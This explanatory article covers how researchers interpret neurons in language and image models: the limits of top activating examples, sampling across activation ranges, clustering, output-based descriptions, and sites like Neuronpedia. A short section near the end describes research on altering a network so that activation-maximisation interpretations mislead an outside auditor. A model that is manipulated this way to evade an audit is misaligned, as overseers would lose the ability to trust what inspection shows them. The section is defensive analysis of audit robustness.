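| Online novels | 198,085 | somebody takes an object out of a bag or pocket |

The fourth source was a random sample of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have formed a clear hypothesis that seemed well supported, but the other datasets would have contradicted it.

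To find out how common this is, the researchers read lists of ten sentences and noted any pattern that at least three of the sentences shared. Each list contained a neuron's top examples, the top examples for a random direction (a random mixture of all the neurons), or sentences drawn at random. Two people read each list, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether it contained top examples or random sentences.

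| Type of list | Lists | Both readers found a pattern | Only one reader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random lists provide a comparison that Geva and colleagues' experiment with graduate students lacked. People do find patterns in random sentences, but much less often than in top examples, so the patterns in top examples are mostly real. But they don't carry over from one dataset to another. Readers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets. The sample was small, and because the 25 lists are spread over four datasets, they probably cover fewer than 25 neurons.

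If each neuron stood for one concept, a random mixture of neurons should look less meaningful than a single neuron, so the result for random directions would be harder to explain. But the "neurons" in this experiment are entries in a layer's output vector, not MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues argue that such vectors have no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect single entries to be more meaningful than other directions. The experiment shows that a convincing list of top examples is weak evidence for a single meaning, but it leaves open whether MLP neurons are more meaningful than random directions.

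### Why the pattern changes with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, each dataset covers only a narrow part of English. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy from BERT's vector for the sentence alone. The top examples from Quora and from novels therefore come from different regions of the vector space and need not look alike.

Second, BERT gives similar vectors to similar sentences. If one question about song lyrics has an extreme value in some direction, other questions about song lyrics probably do too. The top ten therefore tend to share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with songs. This would explain why random directions also produced patterns.

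Third, readers sometimes see patterns that aren't there. They also differed in how readily they found patterns, from an average of 0.56 per list for one reader to 1.6 for another.

Unusual sentences made the lists less varied. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. The effect persisted after the researchers removed the most unusual 10%, so these sentences don't fully explain it. Counting how many neurons' lists a text appears in is still useful, because a text that strongly activates many neurons is poor evidence about any one of them.

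Neel Nanda suggests instead that several properties of the text activate the same neuron, some more strongly than others, and that each dataset contains only some of these properties. The top examples from a dataset then all show the strongest property it contains. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9 on questions about songs, 0.8 on sentences that begin with a date and 0.7 on sentences in which somebody takes an object out of a pocket. The top examples would be song questions on Quora, sentences that begin with a date in an encyclopedia without such questions, and the pocket sentences in a novel with neither. A description based on any one of these lists would be correct but incomplete.

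If Nanda is right, neuron 221 responds to at least three things, and a researcher can find them all by searching enough datasets. If the patterns come mainly from similar sentences having similar vectors, they may reflect the datasets more than the neuron. Each explanation could be right for some neurons. Testing neuron 221 on newly written sentences would help show which one applies to it. If sentences about songs reliably activate it more than similar sentences about films or books, the neuron probably does respond to songs.

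### Scanning the training data

Nanda warns that a neuron for fiction in general can look like a neuron for romance novels if most of the fiction in the dataset is romance. He suggests searching the same mixture of text that the model was trained on, which at least avoids hypotheses that depend on an unusual dataset.

He considers this only a partial solution, and the BERT results suggest why. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of novels, so two of the three patterns for neuron 221 came from the kinds of text it had learned from. Merging those sources into one corpus would produce a single list, but that list could show only one of the patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's ten highest activations in every pair of datasets. In 62% of cases, all ten from one dataset were higher than all ten from the other, so a merged top ten would contain nothing from the dataset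 with the lower activations.

It is therefore better to keep a separate list for each source as well as a combined one. This requires no extra runs of the model and very little storage. A pattern that appears in the lists from several sources is more likely to be general. If a pattern appears in only one list, its description should include the source's name.

The training distribution is less clear for chat models. They are trained first on web pages, books and code, and then on conversations, instructions and ratings of their own answers. Developers rarely publish the later data. If a neuron responds when the model is about to refuse a request, a scan of web text alone could easily miss that pattern or show a weaker one instead. Choi and colleagues' equal mix of public chats and web text is a reasonable substitute for the training data. A researcher could also include the model's own answers,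 because they make up much of the text the model processes in a long conversation. The conversations should use the model's own chat format, and again it helps to list their top examples separately.

Another way to depend less on the corpus is to use the model's weights to work out what a neuron responds to. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) does this for the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Attention in that layer mixes information from the preceding tokens, and each token's share depends on a sum over all of them. For some attention heads, this sum stays fairly stable across texts of the same type. The method measures the sum on a single "calibration" text and then treats the heads' combined output as a simple weighted summary of the preceding tokens. Together with the model's weights, this summary shows which contexts should activate a neuron. The method found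 hundreds of neurons that respond to general properties of the preceding text, including some that had not activated on the calibration text. Later layers are harder to analyze this way because their inputs have already passed through other neurons.

### The strongest activations are a small part of the range

A list of top examples covers only the highest activations, even if the corpus is ideal. The measure that Elhage and colleagues used to compare SoLU neurons with ordinary ones had this problem. Nanda, a co-author, thinks the results are much better evidence that the neurons respond strongly to a pattern than that they respond only to it.

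Weaker activations are a particular concern in SoLU models because these models apply LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. The next table shows the effect on two inputs in a layer with four neurons, leaving out the weights that LayerNorm learns.

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
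| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The first input activates one neuron strongly, while the second represents a pattern spread over several neurons. Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activations before LayerNorm, where the highest value for the first input is almost nine times that for the second. The rest of the model receives the activations after LayerNorm, where the highest value for the first input is less than twice that for the second. Inputs like the second would rarely appear among the top examples, although the model can still use the pattern they represent. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that SoLU hides some patterns in this way, but they still consider SoLU a net gain because people can understand more of the neurons.

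Templeton and colleagues named one sparse autoencoder feature after the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. To check the weaker ones, they took about 1,000 of the feature's activations and had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well each text matched the feature's description. Texts with weaker activations matched less well, and some were about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges or monuments.

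Critics of the feature's name argue that it describes only the strongest activations. By their reading of the ratings, the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. If they are right, an active feature does not justify concluding that the model is processing something about the bridge, unless the activation is high.

Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. They don't expect very weak activations to mean much, and they have seen that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without much harm to the autoencoder's reconstruction. They add that weaker activations often fall on related ideas. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure activates weakly on assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through.

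The reply is right about individual tokens, because a neuron adds a · w_out to the layer's output, so an activation of 9 adds nine times as much as an activation of 1. But weak activations can be so common that they contribute more in total. The argument also doesn't apply equally to every kind of unit. Neuron 9634 in OLMo-7B, for example, shows a clearer pattern in some of its weaker activations than in its highest ones.

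To cover a neuron's whole activation range, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each dataset into five equal bands by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each band. For 23–30% of the combinations of neuron and token, depending on the dataset, the count rose or fell steadily from the lowest band to the highest. Only 1.7% would do so by chance. For 1.6% of combinations, the count rose steadily in all four datasets or fell steadily in all four. Given the rates within each dataset, this would happen for only about 0.06% of combinations if the datasets were unrelated.

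So the middle of the range also contains information, and some of it is more consistent across datasets than the top examples are. It can also be almost impossible to see in a top-ten list. For neuron 275, "quick" becomes steadily rarer in the Quora questions as the activation rises, but nobody would notice its absence from ten sentences. These figures are for units in BERT's output, which are nearly always active to some degree, and may not hold for sparse autoencoder features.

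### Sampling from the whole range

Stratified sampling shows more of a neuron's activation range than the top examples do. It divides the range into bands and takes some examples at random from each. Suppose a neuron activates on 20,000 texts in a corpus, with activations up to 10. The table gives invented results for five bands, with four texts drawn from each.

| Activation | Texts in the band | Subjects of the four sampled texts |
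|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 40 | chess openings (4) |
| 6–8 | 160 | chess (3), the board game Go (1) |
| 4–6 | 800 | chess (1), poker (2), Go (1) |
| 2–4 | 3,000 | football tactics (2), poker (1), a military campaign (1) |
| 0–2 | 16,000 | a business plan (1), no clear connection (3) |

Judging by the top ten texts, which all come from the first band, the neuron seems to respond to chess openings, but the sample suggests that it responds to strategy in general and most strongly to chess.

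We can also estimate how much of the neuron's activity each label covers by weighting each band by its size. Chess accounts for all of the first band, three quarters of the second and a quarter of the third, which gives 40 + 120 + 200 = 360 texts, or 1.8% of the total. Strategy accounts for all of the first four bands and a quarter of the last, which gives 8,000 texts, or 40%. Half of those 8,000 are extrapolated from one business plan, so a reliable estimate would need many more than four texts from the largest band.

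The same example shows that weak activations can add up to more than strong ones. If each text has the middle activation of its band, the 40 texts in the first band contribute 360 to the sum of all activations, or 1.2% of it, while the 16,000 texts in the last band contribute 16,000.

In a simple random sample of 20 activating texts, on average 16 would come from the lowest band and only one from the three highest bands together. A reader would probably conclude that the neuron has no clear meaning. A random sample shows well what the neuron usually does, but it has too few examples of what the neuron does when it is strongly active.

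The result also depends on how the bands are defined. The table uses bands of equal width. If each of the five bands held the same number of texts, the top band would contain the 4,000 texts with activations above 2, and only about 9% of them would be about chess. Bands of equal width better show how the meaning changes with the activation, but a page that uses them should also give the number of texts in each band. Otherwise, readers may assume that the top band contains as many texts as the others.

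Setting the limits of the bands takes some planning, because a neuron's maximum isn't known until the scan finishes. You can estimate the limits from a small part of the corpus first, or update them during the scan with an algorithm that estimates percentiles from a few running values without storing all the activations.

None of these samples can show where the neuron fails to activate, because they contain only texts that activate it. If the neuron in the example doesn't activate on most texts about chess, the label "chess" is misleading in a different way. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates on text that matches its description than how well its activating texts match the description. A researcher can get a rough idea by searching the corpus for "chess" and checking the neuron's activation on a random sample of the results.

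### Grouping the examples of a polysemantic neuron

For a polysemantic neuron, a single list can hide all but the strongest pattern, and a single description may be a vague compromise between several. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that groups the examples before describing them:

1. Run the model on excerpts of 512 tokens and take 1,000 of them from the top 1% by average activation.
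2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a separate language model, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
3. Sort the excerpts into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors.
4. Give the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each cluster to a language model, which writes one description per cluster.

OpenAI listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, meaning it responds to only one thing. But PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and words such as "a" and "an" before a noun.

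The algorithm always makes five clusters, even if the neuron has only one meaning, so PRISM also measures how similar the five descriptions are. If all five mention units of time, the neuron probably responds to units of time.

To test a description, a language model writes texts that match it, and the score is AUROC, the probability that such a text activates the neuron more than a control text does. A useless description should score about 0.5. These are the scores for GPT-2 XL neurons:

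| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM descriptions taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Descriptions of clusters of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Bills and colleagues' single descriptions of the same model's neurons scored 0.64. It is not fair to compare this with the 0.85 that *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* emphasises, which is the score of the best of five descriptions, because having five attempts helps even when the descriptions are wrong. The best of five descriptions from other neurons scored 0.65, and PRISM's average is also close to 0.64. The better evidence for the method is the gap between 0.85 and 0.65, which suggests that at least one cluster usually captures something real.

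The advantage was smaller for other models. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best of five descriptions scored 0.71. For sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma, the best of five scored 0.57 and 0.54, no better than single descriptions from a competing method. Clustering therefore seems most useful for neurons and may add less for features, which are supposed to have one meaning each.

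PRISM still uses only the top 1% of excerpts, so it can't find patterns that activate the neuron more weakly. Ranking by average activation also favours neurons that are active throughout a text over those that respond strongly to one token. For neurons that respond to one token, a researcher could rank by maximum activation and compare only the text around the peak. Clustering takes little compute because it works on a saved list of perhaps 1,000 examples and doesn't need the original model.

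### What activates a neuron and what the neuron does

Top examples show what activates a neuron, but not how the neuron affects what the model writes, which can be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. From the top examples alone, it would look like a feature for business news. But it also makes words related to war more likely, which suggests that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

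They compared three ways of describing a neuron or feature. In each case, a language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the description from different evidence:

- **Top examples:** the texts that activate the feature most.
- **Vocabulary projection:** the tokens that the feature's output direction makes most and least likely. For a neuron, this direction is w_out. The method multiplies it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into next-token predictions, and takes 50 tokens from each end of the result.
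- **Token change:** the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers set the feature to a high value. They did this on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each.

In one of the two tests, the input test, another language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had a higher average activation. This test is hard for sparse features, because a description fails if the feature activates on none of the ten sentences.

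In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued short prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, which gave three sets of 12 texts. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the feature's description, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested about 12,000 neurons and features from four language models. Top examples gave better results on the input test, and the other two methods gave better results on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15–30%. Combining the methods usually worked best, and for Gemma 2 the combinations were 6–10% better than the best single method on both tests.

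They also compared descriptions from top examples and vocabulary projection by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

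For example, the top examples of one feature suggested references to political events and milestones, while its output tokens suggested days, weeks and months. Neither description is wrong, but amplifying this feature probably wouldn't make the model write about politics.

Vocabulary projection also needs no corpus and much less compute than a scan. Projecting all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 4.8 × 10^14 operations, roughly 3,000 times fewer than scanning 100 million tokens. In some cases, projection can partly replace the scan. For one set of Gemma features, descriptions based on the two output methods together scored only 3.5 points lower on the input test than those based on top examples.

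The output methods can also help find activating inputs that a scan missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that had no activating examples on Neuronpedia and wrote prompts based on their output tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. Nearly three quarters of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and one token. Activations near the start of a text are often unusual, so it isn't clear how many of these features would activate in ordinary writing.

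The output methods can mislead too. Vocabulary projection works less well in early layers, where a neuron may act mainly by changing the input to later neurons. It also can't describe something that has no obvious words, such as a position in the text. When a gated neuron's activation is negative, it makes the "most likely" tokens less likely. Amplifying a feature can push it well above the values it reaches on real text, so the output test shows what the feature can make the model do, which may differ from the feature's normal effect.

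As a precaution, a researcher can easily print the output tokens the neuron most promotes next to its top examples. If they match, the researcher has some independent support for the hypothesis. If they don't, the neuron may respond to one thing and promote another, or the hypothesis may be wrong.

### Can somebody manipulate the list?

All of these problems can occur in a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) consider a person who alters an image network to deceive anyone trying to interpret it. They treat this as an optimisation problem and demonstrate several ways to change the interpretations that popular methods produce. They cover both methods that choose the most activating images from a dataset and methods that generate them.

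A top-ten list from a million images might be vulnerable to manipulation because it depends directly on only 0.001% of them. If additional training raises a neuron's activation on ten other images far enough, they replace the whole list, and the neuron could in principle respond to everything else much as before. A sample from several activation bands would be harder to manipulate because many more activations would have to change. Using a corpus the attacker has not seen should also help, although an attack that works on a whole category of images could carry over to new ones.

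This manipulation is a minor concern for most research on public models, since nobody has much reason to disguise a neuron. It matters more if an outside auditor uses top examples to check a model whose developer wants it to pass. Nanfack and colleagues studied convolutional networks, so their results don't show how difficult the manipulation would be in a large language model.

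## How do neuron websites help people form and test hypotheses?

Most researchers look up neurons in published scans instead of running their own. One group scans a model and publishes the results, usually with a web page for each neuron.

A scan of a mid-sized language model costs only a few dollars in GPU time, so neuron websites mostly save people work. Suppose a scan takes two days to write and check, and 500 people later use the results. If each had run the scan themselves, together they would have spent about $2,000 on GPUs and 1,000 working days.

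Computation matters more for image networks. OpenAI's *Microscope*, the announcement of a website for browsing such networks, estimates that visualising them systematically can take hundreds of GPU hours. The website also cut the time needed to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds. Someone who waits three minutes for each neuron can see 20 in an hour, and will probably choose neurons they already have a guess about. When pages load in seconds, they have time to look at the neighbouring neurons as well.

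Saved examples are cheap to host, but letting visitors run the model on their own text requires a GPU for as long as the site exists. Neuronpedia saves the results of searches across many features because repeating a search would take about ten seconds, or much longer when the GPUs are busy. It doesn't save tests of a single feature, which need little GPU time.

### From Microscope to Neuronpedia

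OpenAI released Microscope in April 2020. The number of image networks it covers is given as both eight and nine in its announcement. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Microscope* (2020), it shows dataset images that strongly activate a neuron, images that illustrate what the network has learned to detect, and plots of the neuron's response to families of synthetic images. Every neuron has its own link.

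Neel Nanda's Neuroscope did the same for language models in 2022, with a page per neuron that shows little besides its top 20 texts. Nanda also wrote an interactive version, which loads a model and displays one neuron's activations on any text the user types. Users have to choose the neuron first. *Interactive Layerscope* is a version that displays a whole layer at once, because its developers didn't know which neuron to choose.

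OpenAI's viewer for GPT-2 XL followed in May 2023. It added random samples and automated explanations, which are short descriptions written by a language model. OpenAI later included a neuron viewer in Transformer Debugger (2024), a set of tools for small language models. According to Gerstner and Schütze, this viewer shows examples from several parts of the activation range, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. It also lists related neurons and the tokens that best match a neuron's input and output weights.

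Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data from OpenAI and Neuroscope. It soon became a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's, according to Lin's *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025). The scores were not fully reliable, because the scoring model often ignored context. If a neuron responded to "cat" after a colour, the explanation "the word 'cat'" could score higher than a more accurate one that mentioned the colour.

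In early 2024 Johnny Lin, the site's founder, dropped the game and turned Neuronpedia into a research platform, mainly for sparse autoencoder features. In March 2025 he released the code, with more than 4 terabytes of data on 11 models. The data included over 60 million features and similar units, with about 50 stored activations for each. Researchers can now run their own copy of the site with their own model and keep it private.

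By November 2026, Neuronpedia had over five terabytes of data and had returned to neurons on a large scale. The *Introduction* in its documentation lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models, although the home page lists nine models. The home page also lists 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each described a different neuron, they would cover only about 15% of the neurons.

The older sites are less dependable. Gerstner and Schütze noted in February 2026 that Neuroscope is not updated with newer models. OpenAI's announcement of Microscope is still online, but links in older articles to the Microscope and GPT-2 XL viewers may no longer work. A newer site on Hugging Face could replace Microscope for InceptionV1. According to its page *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, the site shows ten top ImageNet images for each neuron and a crop of the region most responsible for each activation.

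Anyone who builds a project on one of these sites should save the pages they cite or download the data. Neuronpedia provides each feature's data in a machine-readable format, but Lin has asked users not to request 100,000 features in a loop and offers to send bulk data instead.

### What is on a neuron page?

Neuronpedia's pages for features and neurons have much the same layout. The largest part is the list of top examples, with each token coloured by its activation. The colours show whether the neuron responds to a single token or stays active over a whole passage. Visitors can switch between short snippets and full texts, and the full texts are worth reading before deciding what the examples have in common.

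A histogram shows how many tokens fall into each range of activation values. If nearly all the values are close to zero, with a thin tail of high ones, the top examples represent a small part of what the neuron does. A second peak at high values may come from a separate pattern.

The page also gives the feature's activation density, or firing frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active. On Neuronpedia, one feature has a density of 0.041% over 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens. That is about 1,290 active tokens, so a list of 20 top examples would contain less than 2% of them.

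Firing frequency can reveal a problem with a label. Neuronpedia labels another feature as occurrences of the word "test", and the tokens it promotes, including " tests", " examination" and " examine", fit that label. But the feature's density is 2.54%, meaning it fires on about one token in 39. The word "test" is far less common than that in ordinary text, so the feature must also respond to many other things. A similar feature, which most strongly promotes " testing", has a density of 0.011%, or about one token in 9,000, which is much more plausible for a feature that responds mainly to one word.

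Two lists show the output tokens that the feature makes most and least likely, with a score for each. The scores can be compared within a list, but have no absolute meaning. For the feature with a density of 0.041%, the automated explanation is about technical descriptions of user interfaces. But the tokens the feature promotes most are " typical" and " example", followed by others such as " sample" and "örnek", which is Turkish for "example". Another entry, "ä¾ĭ", is how the site displays the bytes of 例, the Chinese character for "example". The feature may therefore help the model introduce examples, and descriptions of user interfaces may only be where it did this most often in the corpus. The scores run only from −0.07 to 0.10, so both this explanation and the automated one are hypotheses to test.

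An explanation comes with the name of the model that wrote it, but many have no score, and two models can explain the same neuron very differently. For neuron 0 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia has one explanation by GPT-4 Turbo, about names of people and places, and one by GPT-5, about a particular NBA player and sequences of repeated numerals. The first explanation could cover the player's name, but not the numerals. For neuron 2771 in the same layer, the explanation is that there is no specific pattern, and it wrongly calls the neuron "Neuron 4". Neuronpedia shows these explanations in the same place on the page where it would show a good one.

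Below the explanation is a box where users can test their own text. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* describes testing new text as a crucial part of checking whether a researcher has understood a feature, because top examples can be misleading. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* also describes how users can vote on explanations, add new ones, comment on a feature and save it to a list.

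### From a page to a tested claim

A page with a clear pattern gives the researcher a hypothesis. Testing it usually involves six steps:

1. Read the top examples, and examples from lower ranges if the page has them. Note the token on which each one peaks.
2. Write down a hypothesis and at least one alternative that fits the same examples.
3. Write new texts and predict, before running them, which will activate the neuron.
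4. Delete, replace and cut tokens in a text that activates the neuron to find out which ones matter.
5. Check which output tokens the neuron makes more likely.
6. Remove the neuron's contribution and measure what changes in the model's predictions.

The first four steps need only the page and its test box. The last two usually require writing some code, although Neuronpedia lets visitors amplify or suppress many features in the browser.

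The alternative in step 2 is important because most hypotheses are too broad or too narrow. If the top examples are all about forks, the neuron may respond only to forks or to cutlery in general. Testing more sentences about forks cannot show which, but testing one about spoons might.

Neuronpedia's pages sometimes give two competing hypotheses about a feature. For feature 23632 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, GPT-4 Turbo's explanation is the phrasal verb "take up", as in starting a hobby, and a user's explanation is the word "up" and the word after it. "She decided to take up painting" fits both, so it is a poor test. "He looked up and" fits only the user's explanation. If it activates the feature about as strongly as the first sentence does, GPT-4 Turbo's explanation is too narrow.

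For another feature from the same autoencoder, GPT-4 Turbo's explanation on Neuronpedia is the word "here" in a narrative or explanatory context. A user instead listed the phrases "so here", "but here", "well here" and "and here", and added that the feature detects "I", "they", "are" or "you" immediately afterwards. The user's explanation is easier to test because it gives a definite prediction for almost any sentence. If it is right, "I left my keys here" should not activate the feature, and "but here they" should activate it on both "here" and "they".

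### How a careless edit confirms the wrong description

Suppose a neuron's top examples all contain "Eiffel Tower", and the neuron activates on "Tower". The tokenizer splits the name into " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". A researcher finds that deleting either "Eiffel" or "Tower" removes the activation, while deleting all the words before the name doesn't change it. They might reasonably conclude that the neuron detects the Eiffel Tower.

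In Nanda's example, the researcher has missed the possibility that the neuron depends only on " E", "iff" and " Tower", and that the third token has no effect. The table compares what the two hypotheses predict.

| Edit | Neuron needs all four tokens | Neuron ignores "el" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the words before the name | active | active |
| Delete "Eiffel" | inactive | inactive |
| Delete "Tower" | inactive | inactive |
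| Replace "el" with another token | inactive | active |

Only the fourth edit can distinguish between the two hypotheses. The first three are the obvious ones to try, but they give the same result whichever hypothesis is true, so repeating them doesn't help. A researcher would think of the fourth only after looking at the tokens.

Nanda admits that the example is contrived and that one could reasonably ignore the difference between these two neurons. But the same mistake can hide larger differences, for instance if the missing token determines whether the neuron also responds to other towers.

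A more systematic approach is to replace each token in turn with a random one and record the activation every time. A text of 30 tokens needs 30 runs, or a few hundred with several replacements per token, which is still very little computation. Inserting random tokens between the existing ones shows whether the words have to be next to each other. Replacing words with synonyms and opposites shows whether the neuron responds to the meaning or only to the specific word.

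To find out how much context a neuron needs, the researcher can run only the k tokens ending at the peak and lower k until the activation drops. If it stays high with two tokens, the neuron probably responds to a short phrase. If it falls steadily as the text gets shorter, the neuron may depend on clues about the topic spread across the text. Results from very short texts need some caution, because activations near the start of a text are often unusual.

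Edits to ordinary text can also change the tokens by accident. " Claire" with a space before it can be one token, while "Claire" at the start of a line becomes "Cl" and "aire". Moving the name to the start of the text therefore changes its tokens as well as its position and context. It's safer to split the text into a list of tokens, edit the list and check that each entry is still a single token. Replacing a token instead of deleting it also keeps the other tokens in the same positions.

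### Working through a real neuron

Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B has output weights that point towards the word "again". Its two lists of input weights, w_gate and w_in, are very similar to each other and both point away from "again". Gerstner and Schütze knew this from the weights before they looked at any examples.

If the two lists are similar, the gate value and the second factor should usually have the same sign, so their product should usually be positive. The statistics on the neuron's page in GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze's website, refuted this prediction. In 67.7% of cases the gate value was positive and the second factor negative, which makes the activation negative, so at most 32.3% of the activations can be positive.

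You can't tell the neuron's role from its highest activations. The top two are on "door", where the next word is "often", and on the last part of "volcanoes", where the next word is "body". The link to "again" appears only in examples where both factors are negative, such as those that peak on "once". Gerstner and Schütze found this combination 17.34% of the time.

Two hypotheses fit these examples. In the both-negative case, the neuron may respond to the word "once", or it may respond whenever "again" is a plausible next word. Four short texts could help to separate them:

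| Text, with the activation read on the last word | If it responds to "once" | If it responds to a plausible "again" |
|---|---|---|
| The home team had lost once | strong | strong |
| He visited Rome only once | strong | weak |
| After failing the exam, she took it | weak | strong |
| After finding the book, she took it | weak | weak |

The second and third texts are the informative ones. The model calculates a probability for "again" after each text, so a researcher doesn't have to judge by intuition whether the word is plausible there. With a few hundred texts, the researcher could check whether the neuron's activation rises with that probability.

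The output check is easy here because the neuron is in the last layer. Apart from the final normalisation, no later computation changes its contribution. Its effect on the score, or logit, of a token is about

a × (w_out · u)

where u is the list of weights that the model uses to compute that token's score. In the both-negative case, a is at most 1.58. Suppose w_out · u is 0.8 for "again", which is an invented value. The neuron then adds about 1.26 to the score. If the model gives "again" a probability of 30%, removing the neuron would lower it to about 11%, assuming that the other scores don't change.

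In an ablation, the researcher runs the model with the neuron's activation set to some neutral value and compares the predictions with the model's usual ones. Zero is the simplest value, but it is a poor choice for a neuron whose activation is usually negative, because zero would be unusual for that neuron. The neuron's average activation, or its activation on another random text, is often better. The researcher should also ablate the neuron on texts where it shouldn't matter, and ablate a few random neurons on the same texts for comparison.

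Ablating one neuron may have little effect even if the hypothesis is right, because other neurons can do the same job. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, so removing just one of them might have little effect. In a task that asks for the capital of the state a city is in, the study also found small groups of neurons that represent individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state. Changing these groups changed the model's answer, so it can help to ablate neurons with similar top examples together.

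The "again" hypothesis describes only the strongest activations in this group. Both factors are negative at 17.34% of positions, or about 3.5 million tokens in a corpus of 20 million, and "again" can be a likely continuation at no more than a small fraction of them. What the neuron does at the other positions is still unknown.

### What browsing has found

OpenAI says quick browsing led researchers to discover high-low frequency detectors, which are neurons in image networks that respond where a finely textured area meets a smooth one. Few people would have thought to write a test for such a neuron. The researchers later traced the weights that produce the response and found similar neurons in other image networks.

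A neuron's weights are a good check on a hypothesis about what it detects because they don't depend on the choice of images. In *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, one neuron appears to detect circles. Its input weights show that the network builds it from curve detectors and a simpler circle detector in earlier layers. If the strongest inputs had come from colour detectors, the description would have been doubtful.

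A second visualisation method offers a weaker check. Feucht and Bau discuss a Spider-Man neuron in CLIP, a network that links images with text. Goh and colleagues, who discovered the neuron, used dataset examples and images computed to activate it as evidence that it responds to Spider-Man. The two methods use different procedures, so they are unlikely to share a mistake caused by the dataset, but both show only what activates the neuron most.

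People can also look for the same neuron in a separately trained model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared the neurons of five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently activated on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. A neuron found by browsing is less likely to be an accident if it has such a counterpart.

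People can also use published scans to answer questions that no single page would. Using the data behind GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between how similar a neuron's w_in and w_out are and how often its gate value is positive. The analysis takes only a few lines of code because somebody has already run the model.

OpenAI listed a GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's clusters of examples later suggested several. This doesn't clearly refute OpenAI's suggestion, because PRISM always makes five clusters, even for a neuron with one meaning.

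### Benefits and risks

Neuron websites let people with no GPU and little experience do this research. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment (2024 Mar)* features a course participant who chose "search for patterns in neuroscope and see if they hold up" as a first project. People playing a game contributed thousands of the explanations on Neuronpedia.

Links also make claims easier to check. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher who suspects that a car detector combines a wheel detector with a window detector. With a link to each neuron, colleagues can look at all three within a minute. They can also be sure they have the same network, which matters for InceptionV1 because it has five versions. For language models, a reference should include the model, the layer, the index and whether counting starts at zero. Neuron 31.9634 in OLMo-7B is in the last of 32 layers, but a reader who counts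 from one would look for it in the second-to-last.

The main drawback of a shared page is that everyone sees the same examples. If 100 people read one page and agree about the neuron, their agreement is no stronger evidence about the corpus than agreement among five, because the same unusual documents would mislead them all. Neuronpedia's pages also use different corpora (SlimPajama, the Pile or OpenWebText, depending on the autoencoder), so two features can look different partly because their examples come from different sources. The remedy is to test the hypothesis on text from another source.

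Readers can easily mistake a feature's label for a fact, especially if they never open the feature's page. Neuronpedia lets visitors search over 50 million features by the meaning of their explanations. A search for "deception" can return features with a misleading label and miss a relevant one whose label is about something else. The site can also run a text through the model and list the features that respond most. This doesn't depend on labels, so it is a useful second search.

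People also tend to choose striking neurons. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment, two readers both found a pattern in 14% of lists of random sentences. At that rate, someone who browsed 100 meaningless lists would find about 14 convincing, and could publish only the best three. Even when the patterns are real, neurons with clear examples may be unusual, as the study of GPT-2 models suggests.

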